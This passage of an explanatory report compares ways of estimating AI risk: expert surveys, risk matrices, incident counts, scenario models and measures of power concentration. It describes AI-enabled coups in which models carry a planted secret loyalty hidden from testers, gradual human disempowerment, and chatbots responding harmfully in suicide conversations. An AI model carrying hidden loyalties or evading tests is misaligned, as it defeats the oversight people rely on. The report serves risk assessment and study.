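How the scale rates political harm matters more for comparing the three sources. It puts authoritarian lock-in, a form of rule that people can no longer end, at the same level as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it may belong closer to 100 million deaths. If so, power centralization could have a larger expected harm than weapons and cyberattacks despite its lower probability of catastrophe, because more of its catastrophes might involve lock-in. The published percentages don't show whether this is the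 case, because experts did not divide their points among the ten areas of harm and may have had different areas in mind.

News coverage can leave out this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts see a 20 per cent risk of AI either acquiring the ability to make dangerous weapons or doing harm that "could kill millions". But the experts assigned that probability to a level of harm that also includes expensive events in which nobody dies.

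The financial levels also have a gap between $10 billion, where the severe level stops, and $100 billion, where the catastrophic level begins. A loss of $50 billion fits neither level. In the pilot version, the catastrophic level began at $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised that threshold because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they left the severe level unchanged. One expert asked which category to choose for a loss in the gap.

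The experts' comments show other differences in how they read the scale. Some put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over the five years. One expert commented that AI financial scams already exceed this amount. On that reading a catastrophe is nearly certain, while an expert who pictures a single $100 billion event may think it very unlikely. If one expert in ten used the annual threshold and answered 100 per cent, and the rest pictured a single event and answered 5 per cent, the average would be 14.5 per cent, which neither group believes.

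Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a year's salary of $100,000, they would lose $100 billion in total. That counts as a catastrophe even if society becomes much richer. The scale measures gross losses and has no rule on whether to subtract gains.

The harm attributed to an AI system also depends on what would happen without it. One expert described a formula for kidney function that works less well for some patients, so fewer of them receive transplants and some die as a result. The expert asked whether to compare the formula with an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance might not cover. The formula leads to more deaths than the test would, but it might save some lives compared with no assessment at all. An assessor should therefore state the alternative before counting the harms.

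None of the ten areas covers harm to AI systems, or harm to animals except through environmental damage. Saeri and colleagues therefore left AI welfare out of their main charts, and they warn against taking its low rating to mean that it is unimportant.

### Whose estimates they are

The experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, so specialists in bioweapons didn't have to guess about data centres. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Because different people rated different risks, part of the difference between two risks' scores may come from the raters. If specialists in one field are more pessimistic by temperament, their risk will look larger.

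Saeri and colleagues note that people may be especially worried about the fields they chose to study, and that those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Most participants (79 per cent) came from Europe or North America. The experts also disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, which is the estimate that matters most for a threshold. Their estimates diverged particularly sharply for risks without a historical record, such as misalignment and power centralization.

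For one question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralization with 23.5 per cent, which roughly agrees with the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a risk outside someone's field may come to mind more easily, or that experts care about harms the scale does not fully capture. The severity ranking is therefore one of several reasonable ways to read the same experts' views.

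### Why forecasting tournaments give far lower figures

Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. The survey's 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range. But Saeri and colleagues point out that the tournaments used a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths instead of 1 million.

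A simple calculation shows how much this could explain. If the probability of at least a given number of deaths falls to a quarter whenever that number rises tenfold, then going from 1 million to 800 million, about 2.9 factors of ten, divides the probability by 4 to the power 2.9, or roughly 56. A probability of 20 per cent for at least a million deaths would then become 0.36 per cent for at least 800 million, close to the tournaments' highest figure. Nobody knows the true rate at which the probability falls, and part of the survey's 21.5 per cent comes from harms other than death, so the example only shows that the two sets of numbers could be consistent.

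The estimates also come from different people, and research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. A researcher could separate this effect from that of the definition by asking both groups the same question with the same threshold. Saeri and colleagues also cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. They describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is a loose standard, since estimates of 2 per cent and 20 per cent would count as consistent.

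Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 24 percentages to infer that the experts thought at least one catastrophe highly likely. They did not ask the experts for that probability, and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. Overlap between the categories also makes the percentages harder to combine, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon may contribute to both the 21.5 and the 21.0 per cent.

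The experts did not follow one rule for rating risks that cause other harms. One gave governance failure a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe because it leads to others, including races and unsafe deployment. Another rated lack of transparency low because its consequences belonged under other headings.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid numerical probabilities and use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each risk goes into a cell, and the cell's colour or score determines its priority. Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts matrices, with entries such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

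Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of risk matrices and showed that they can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. These grids were already popular in fields from terrorism analysis to highway construction, but little research had tested whether they improved decisions.

An invented example shows the error. A likelihood below 10 per cent gets 1 point, 10 to 50 per cent gets 2, and above 50 per cent gets 3. A severity below 10,000 deaths gets 1 point, 10,000 to 1 million gets 2, and above 1 million gets 3. The score is the likelihood points multiplied by the severity points.

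| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Matrix score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical software fails | 12% | 12,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1,440 |
| AI-assisted attack on a power grid | 9% | 900,000 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 81,000 |

The software failure scores twice as high as the attack, although its expected number of deaths is 56 times lower. Its probability is just above a band boundary and the attack's is just below it, while their death tolls differ much more but fall in the same band. Cox calls this loss of detail "range compression". It can be extreme in the top band, where 2 million deaths and human extinction both receive 3 points. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent.

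Risk matrices do worst when more likely risks are less severe. For example, a two-by-two grid might divide probability and severity at 0.5, with both measured from 0 to 1. It rates a risk high if both values are above 0.5, medium if one is and low if neither is. If every risk's probability and severity add up to 0.75, a risk with probability 0.6 and severity 0.15 is rated medium, with an expected harm of 0.09. A risk with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated low, but its expected harm is 0.14. The grid puts every such pair of a medium and a low risk in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would get half of them right on average. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, notes that ranking errors occur even when probability and severity are independent, but that a random ranking can do better than the matrix when they are negatively correlated.

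AI risks plausibly show this negative correlation between frequency and severity. False matches by facial recognition software happen repeatedly and each harms one person or a few, while a permanent loss of control over a superintelligent system could happen only once and would affect everyone. A risk matrix may therefore be least reliable when comparing risks as different as these, which is the comparison a combined assessment most needs.

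People add their own errors when they fill in a risk matrix. An article in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, looked at 30 papers that recommend matrices as best practice. Its list of known faults includes centering bias, which is a tendency to avoid the extreme categories, and category-definition bias, which arises when people understand a label such as "unlikely" differently.

Defenders of matrices reply that they are usable when data are poor. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), though critical of matrices, reports that people praise them most when little or no data exists, and also value them as simple and easy to understand. This defense has some merit, because a group that has never discussed its risks can fill in a grid in an afternoon and find out where its members disagree. Also, if one risk is both more likely and more severe than another, a matrix whose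 scores rise with both likelihood and severity will never rank it lower.

Better bands reduce the errors further. In the UK's National Risk Register, each likelihood band covers probabilities five times as high as the band below. If each severity band covers a tenfold range, two risks in the same cell can differ in expected harm by at most a factor of 50. This maximum applies only if the top severity band has an upper limit, and a band that includes extinction would have to extend to the whole world population.

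But poor data do not justify using a matrix instead of rough numbers. An assessor who is very unsure about the two risks in the table might give the software failure a 5 to 20 per cent probability and 5,000 to 30,000 deaths, and the attack on the power grid a 3 to 20 per cent probability and 300,000 to 1.5 million deaths. Multiplying the low ends and then the high ends gives 250 to 6,000 expected deaths for the software failure and 9,000 to 300,000 for the attack. The ranges do not overlap, so the attack has the larger expected harm even on these rough estimates. If they did overlap, she would know that her evidence could not show which expected harm was larger, and a pair of matrix scores would have hidden that uncertainty.

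## Harms from particular applications: how they are estimated and missed

Applications such as facial recognition and automated credit scoring are already in use, so an assessor can start from harm that has happened. The assessor can either count recorded incidents or model a scenario step by step, which also works for harms too rare to count. Both methods can greatly underestimate the harm, and both can include harm that AI did not cause.

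### Counting recorded incidents

Most counts of AI incidents come from two public collections. Volunteers send news stories to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), by about May 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents and the monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm.

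The counts are rising. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) gives 362 new incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. But as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms recorded

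The rise from 233 to 362 is 55 per cent. If the share of harms recorded stayed the same, harm per use fell by about half if people used AI three times as much in 2025, and rose by 55 per cent if use did not change. If the count rose only because journalists took more interest, the amount of harm did not change.

The number of entries can also overstate or understate the number of victims. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later can be counted as a second incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases in which US chatbot users came to harm through suicide or self-harm, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three cases remained. By contrast, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, lists a whole malware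 campaign as one record, however many people it affected.

A few people decide much of what enters incident records. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters, one of them listed as "Anonymous", supplied more than 70 per cent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and that most of these involved American companies' systems. Collections based on news reports favour sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers who can make themselves heard. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event to report.

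Companies' own statements do little to fill this gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with the risks the companies involved had disclosed to US investors. The filings covered the type of risk in 67 per cent of system failures, but in only 2 per cent of harms to public information, democracy or the distribution of power. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent in November 2024, and its parent company disclosed no such risk in its filings before or after. Under US law, companies must disclose what matters to investors, which explains the pattern. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. An assessor who adds company filings to the databases will therefore mostly find more of the harms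 she already knew about.

### Modelling a scenario

To estimate the risk of something unprecedented, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break the scenario into parts that experts can estimate separately. For deliberate misuse the formula is

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

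They first estimate each part for a world in which attackers do not use AI, then for a world in which attackers do. Invented figures for a type of online extortion show the arithmetic.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7% |
| Loss per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $63 million |

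The expected loss more than triples, even though no part rises by more than half. The chance of success is also a product, of the chances that each step works. If an attack needs five steps and each works 55 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones worked, the attack succeeds about 5 per cent of the time. Raising each step to 59 per cent brings that to about 7 per cent. A modest improvement in a model's abilities can therefore matter a good deal if it helps at every step.

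The figures without AI come from historical data and case studies. For the figures with AI, Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They name one task and ask experts what the chance of success would be if that were the hardest task a model could reliably do. This is a Delphi study like the survey of 272 experts, except that the participants discuss their answers. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, and a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a range for the result. To check the estimates without AI, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. That is a good sign for cybersecurity, where there is a record to compare with, but weak evidence about fields without one.

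*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For seven of them, expected losses were higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI. Losses rose further with a hypothetical system that could do every task in the benchmarks. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the increases, and none was the main factor for every kind of attack.

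Nine human experts estimated only one of the scenarios. For the rest, a language model simulated five experts with different backgrounds. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase in losses, possibly more than ten times as large. In two scenarios, AI seemed to lower the risk. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, but the result is doubtful because they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the rare, very large losses and so lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The risk model is more useful for finding which of its parts people disagree about.

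Several simplifications lower the result. From 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method types, the researchers mostly chose ones that had occurred before. They assumed that no attack could succeed by a route they had not listed. They did not let the number of attackers grow as success became more likely, although easier profits would presumably attract more criminals. They also say the method probably underestimates risks with a few enormous losses. If 999 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $1.1 million, but an estimate that omits the largest attack would be $100,000.

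Other gaps push the estimate up or bias it in an unclear direction. The cyber study doesn't model how defenders would respond, and they can use AI too. Attackers rarely publicise failures, which makes the success rate look too high, while undetected attacks make the number of attempts look too low.

Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for bias or job losses, and it does not produce a total for all risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers do not agree on the best current method. Risk models of this kind were developed in nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can list most of the ways a machine might fail, but nobody can do that for an AI system that will answer any question from anyone.

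### Harm that nobody reports or traces to AI

Before a harm appears in a database, someone has to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it, and pass the record on to someone who publishes it. The published report then has to reach the database and fit its definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as six successive filters whose effects multiply. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, one in 64 would remain. Nobody knows the real shares, and they surely differ between a fatal crash and an unfair credit score.

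Coverage also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, explains that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. It judges that underreporting heavily outweighs the increase from public interest. Companies' own figures have a different fault, because a company that spends more on detection finds more violations and so appears worse than one that doesn't check for them.

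Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate, without relying on reports, the number of US conversations about suicide or self-harm in which a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025. For their estimate, they started from OpenAI's published figure that about 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They combined it with the number of US users and OpenAI's data on how often its models respond badly.

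| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

Underreporting does not explain all of the gap between eight cases and 6.4 million conversations. The database cases mostly involve people who were hurt or in danger, whereas the estimate counts bad replies, many of which may have led to no injury. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Still, the table shows how total harm can rise by two-thirds while harm per conversation falls. With rough allowances for error, Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59 per cent probability that use rose and harm per conversation fell, so even this trend is uncertain.

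Some records of AI-related harm never mention AI. In the Tennessee woman's case, a lawsuit revealed the role of the facial recognition software. If the police file had said only that officers followed "an investigative lead", her arrest would have looked like an ordinary mistake. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. Each applicant sees one refusal, nobody has the money to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. Reports that do mention AI rarely establish the cause of the harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases lack the activity logs and system details that investigators need.

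### Small harms and many uses

If a pricing algorithm overcharges 100 million people by $20 each, they lose $2 billion in total. On the severity scale that the 272 experts used, each person's loss is negligible, but the total is severe. Few people will complain about $20, so an assessor who waits for complaints will probably record nothing. To find the total, she has to estimate the average loss and multiply it by the number of people affected. Small harms can also build up to a catastrophe, which adding up the separate losses would not show.

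Sometimes the people affected are content with what happened. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments or lead the user to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. If the true rate were one in 2,000 and people held 100 million such conversations a day, there would be 50,000 severe cases a day. The study measured the potential for harm, and in most cases the researchers could not see what users did next. Among the conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average, so user complaints would be a poor way to find them.

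The same rate can therefore look tiny or enormous depending on the unit. Suppose an application has a one in ten million chance of seriously harming someone each time it is used, and people use it a billion times a day. Then

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100 harms a day

and 100 × 365 = 36,500 harms a year. Someone who rates the risk per use will call it negligible, and someone who rates it per year will call it a public health problem. If p is the chance of harm per use and n the number of independent uses in a year, the expected number of harms is np, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

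| Uses per day | Expected harms per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.365 | 31% |
| 1 million | 36.5 | Almost 100% |
| 1 billion | 36,500 | Almost 100% |

This ambiguity has legal consequences in the European Union. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act's definition of risk does not specify whether the probability is that of harm in one interaction or harm at some point during the year. The Act lists sensitive uses that normally count as high-risk and so carry mandatory requirements, including a risk management system. Under Article 6(3), however, a provider can take its own system out of the high-risk class if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. The provider in the example could cite the one-in-ten-million probability of harm per interaction and avoid the requirements,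 although its system harms 36,500 people a year.

Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". They describe the incentive but do not document a company that has done it. The same incentive applies to collecting data, since a provider that equates probability with observed frequency can report zero if it has seen no harm. If the true rate is one harm in ten million uses, a provider that tests the application in a million uses has a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, seeing no harm in a million uses rules out only rates above about three in a million, which would mean 3,000 harms a day at a billion uses a day.

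Their remedy is to require estimates under several interpretations of probability. This seems right, because the rate of harm per use and the yearly total answer different questions. The rate shows whether a product is getting safer, or which of two products is safer for the same task, while the total shows how much harm there is to prevent. A regulator who looked only at totals would penalise a popular product that is safer per use than its rivals. Some of the Act's rules don't depend on this calculation. For example, it bans police from using real-time facial recognition to identify people in public places, with exceptions, however unlikely harm may be in a single scan.

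### Harm compared with a world without AI

An assessor can also overestimate the harm from an application by counting harm that would have happened without AI. In the extortion example, criminals with AI take $63 million a year, but they would have taken $20 million without it. AI adds $43 million, so attributing the full $63 million to AI overstates its effect by almost half. The harm that AI adds is called the marginal risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring it for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. The increase should be an absolute number, because 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 per cent more from shark attacks. For a danger that AI creates, such as a system that escapes human control, all of the risk counts because there was none before AI.

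The comparison can also hide growing harm if the baseline moves. Many developers compare a new model with models already on the market instead of with a world without AI. If each new model makes possible 10 per cent more harm than its predecessor, every release looks like a small step, but after eight releases the harm is 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, times what it was. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the practice a slippery slope. A fixed baseline, such as the harm expected with no AI or with the AI of a stated year, avoids the problem but becomes harder to estimate over time.

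Incident databases do not record harms that AI prevented. In the chatbot estimate for 2025, about 8 million of the 12 million conversations about suicide or self-harm had a response that met OpenAI's standard. Some of those responses may have saved a life, and others may have made no difference. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis must subtract the harm AI avoids by displacing other causes of harm. For the chatbots, this means asking whom those users would otherwise have talked to, if anyone.

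AI can sometimes be compared directly with what it replaces. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) compares a pair of human evaluators with a human and an AI in evaluating bids for contracts. Over 200 synthetic cases, decisions were inconsistent 0.2 per cent less often with the AI. This difference is too small to show that the AI improved anything, and two evaluators can agree and both be wrong. The design is still better than counting only the AI's mistakes, because it also measures how often two people disagree without the AI.

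A net figure can hide harms that could be prevented. If a diagnostic tool saves 100 patients who would have died but kills 40 who would have lived, it saves a net 60 lives, but a regulator still needs to know about the 40 deaths because a software correction might prevent them. Similarly, suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people is 1 per cent without AI. Attackers' use of AI would raise it to 1.4 per cent, but defenders' use of AI brings it down to 1.2 per cent. An assessor should report the attackers' 0.4 percentage points alongside the net increase of 0.2, because the first figure alone is twice the net increase and the second alone hides how much depends on the defenders.

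## Power concentrated among AI owners: how it is estimated and missed

A company can gain power over a government without an accident, a crime or a victim who complains, so the incident counts and attack models that work for applications reveal little about this risk. An assessor has to describe the ways AI owners could gain lasting control and estimate how far each has progressed. Researchers have described two: a sudden seizure of power, and a gradual loss of influence by everyone else as they stop mattering to the owners.

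### A sudden seizure

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to move, officials have to keep the ministries running, engineers have to keep the phones working, and any of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check by doing those people's work. The steps are roughly these:

1. AI becomes able to do most of what soldiers, officials, analysts and hackers do.
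2. Armies, ministries and AI companies replace much of their staff with it.
3. A small group gains control over how the systems behave. A leader may openly have them trained to obey him alone. An insider may give them a secret loyalty, which they could pass on to the next models they help to build. Or a company may keep for itself a model far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.
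4. The group gives the order, and too few people remain in the chain of command to stop it.
5. The new rulers use the same systems to watch their opponents and run the state.

A simple calculation shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose a plan needs n people and fails if any of them refuses. If each refuses independently with probability q, the chance that no one refuses is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| People needed | If each has a 1% chance of refusing | If each has a 5% chance of refusing |
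|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |

The figures for 1,000 people are much too low for an actual army, because real coups can survive some refusals and officers often join once they believe others will. Still, the fewer people a plan needs, the more likely it is to succeed. Replacing a thousand people with copies of one AI model also replaces roughly a thousand chances of a refusal with about one, because the copies will usually all obey or all refuse. Training models to refuse illegal orders could therefore be a strong safeguard, but anyone who secretly undid that training would remove the safeguard from every copy at once.

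### A slow loss

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that economies and states serve people's interests largely because they depend on people. In the US, about 60 per cent of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep their human staff lose business to companies that replace them. Workers then lose their wages and, with them, the power to strike or to take their custom elsewhere.

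When a government's tax revenue shifts from wages to the profits of AI companies, it comes to depend on those companies and has less need for a healthy, educated and fairly cooperative population. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. If AI also staffs the police and the army, the government no longer has to worry that its own forces will side with protesters. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace still more people.

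Some obvious remedies could make matters worse. If the government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could buy food, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or other necessities. Relative disempowerment could look like prosperity for a long time.

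This pathway is harder to assign to a source than a coup is. Kulveit and colleagues warn that power may pass to the AI systems because events move too fast for any owner to follow. If a few owners still give the orders at the end, the scenario counts as power concentration. If nobody does, even though every system followed its instructions, the scenario may fit none of the three named sources, and the assessor should count it under unlisted scenarios.

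Estimates for either pathway are scarce and vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial without giving a probability. They quote Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity would go extinct as a result of gradually ceding control to AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives 18 per cent for power centralization, but that figure covers only the years to 2030 and does not separate the two pathways.

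### What an assessor can measure

Neither pathway has a frequency to count, but several of their steps leave traces in public figures.

Companies train and run AI on chips, which outsiders can roughly count. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent, and the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. Ownership is more concentrated than use, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. An assessor needs both figures because the company that uses the chips decides what the AI does, but the company that owns them may be able to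 switch it off.

These shares can change quickly. In one illustration from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. After t years their share is

20% × (4/3)ᵗ

which is 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five. Growth on that scale may prove impossible. Yearly investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion, and once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as manufacturers make more.

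**Revenue.** *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion a year in August 2026. Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. The two companies' combined revenue had grown 3.5-fold since the start of the year. Anthropic's own figure for 31 October was about $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). Revenue measures how much customers buy but not how hard it would be for them to leave. A ministry that could change supplier in a week is in a much stronger position than one that would need five years, even if both pay the same amount.

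Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. Four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it. US agencies treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to the supply chain as it stood in July 2026.

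| Market | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |

Concentration is therefore modest among well-known companies but extreme among their suppliers. The model market looks different when measured by the country where developers are based. Its concentration index nearly doubled from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 by 2026, although the latest figure is based on only 23 models.

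The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about whether power is concentrated. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business relationships instead of sales and concludes that the supply chain is highly concentrated. Among 740 organisations in AI hardware, the top tenth account for 85.5 per cent of the measured total, yet the index is only about 540. These results are compatible because the top tenth is 74 organisations, a small part of the industry but far too many to conspire together. The study adds that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration.

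An AI company could use a much stronger model internally than the one it offers customers, without telling them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how companies divide their computing power among training, experiments, internal AI agents, and customer service requests handled by their models. A growing share for internal agents would suggest that AI is doing more of the company's own research. Companies probably already keep careful records of this split, but outsiders can only estimate it from spending, which lacks the details. An assessor could also ask how many weeks staff have a new model before anyone else does, and how many of them may use it without its usual restrictions.

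This would matter more if AI sped up AI development, because a short lead could then grow. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's stock market prospectus to mean that such self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, because the company believes it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

Anthropic's prospectus contains a rare public figure on control. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that a single special share will give seven people 50.1 per cent of the votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a separate trust will elect most of the directors, but on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. These votes decide who runs the company, but they do not show who could stop an instruction to a model. To estimate that, an auditor would have to count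 the people who must approve a change to the model's training and those who would notice an unapproved change.

For the slow pathway, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of money AI spends unsupervised, and AI's share of economic output, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital. Political signs would include laws too complex for people to follow and the role of AI in courts and security forces. They acknowledge that many of the systems being measured have no outside reference point, so it would be hard to say what level of any indicator is dangerous.

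### Why assessments miss it

An AI may help its owner concentrate power while working exactly as intended. Grey and Segerie class power concentration among the systemic risks, which do not require any AI system to behave badly. Tests of a model check for bad behaviour, such as deception or help with weapons, so a model would get the same scores whether a hospital used it or a general planned to use it in a coup. Some tests may even be misleading, because a model that always does what its operator asks looks safe to someone worried about losing control of it, but it would also help an operator seize power. Tests could in principle detect a secret loyalty, since it is a property of the model, but whoever planted it would try to make it appear only in circumstances that testers are unlikely to reproduce.

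Both pathways also have few precedents. Historians have studied many coups, but none in which AI replaced the army, so past frequencies may overstate or understate the risk. For the slow pathway, Kulveit and colleagues note that people find it hard to see how much they gain from being needed, because they have always been needed. Rentier states are a partial precedent, but even they need human soldiers and officials. An assessor who accepts only observed frequencies will therefore enter zero for both pathways.

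The early stages of power concentration look like ordinary business success. Anthropic's reported revenue grew by about 25 per cent between the end of July and the end of October 2026. That growth could reflect satisfied customers, growing dependence on the company, or both, and the revenue figure alone is not enough to tell which. Growing dependence will also not show up under legal thresholds measured in deaths and money.

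Finally, the assessor may be the owner. An AI company that assesses its own models has much more reason to study how terrorists might misuse them than how its chief executive might. Its assessment can therefore be biased even if it is honest. Suppose that at most one of five companies can seize power, so that their probabilities can be added. Each company believes there is a 0.1 per cent chance that it would seize power and a 2 per cent chance that any given rival would. A regulator who adds up the companies' estimates for themselves gets 0.5 per cent, while adding up their estimates for one another gives 10 per cent, twenty times as high. The second figure may be too high, because companies have reasons to overstate the risk from rivals, but a regulator who collects only self-assessments will never see it.

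Governments have a similar conflict of interest, since the officials who assess the risk may serve a leader who would benefit from it. Outside researchers have less to gain but often lack the means to assess the risk. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that research groups without industrial quantities of computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their most advanced systems. The same paper describes how the gap widens as computing power produces better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more computing power. The 272 experts in the survey judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks. They gave the most responsibility for addressing those risks to developers and governments, which are also the most likely to gain from concentrated power.

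### The case for a lower estimate

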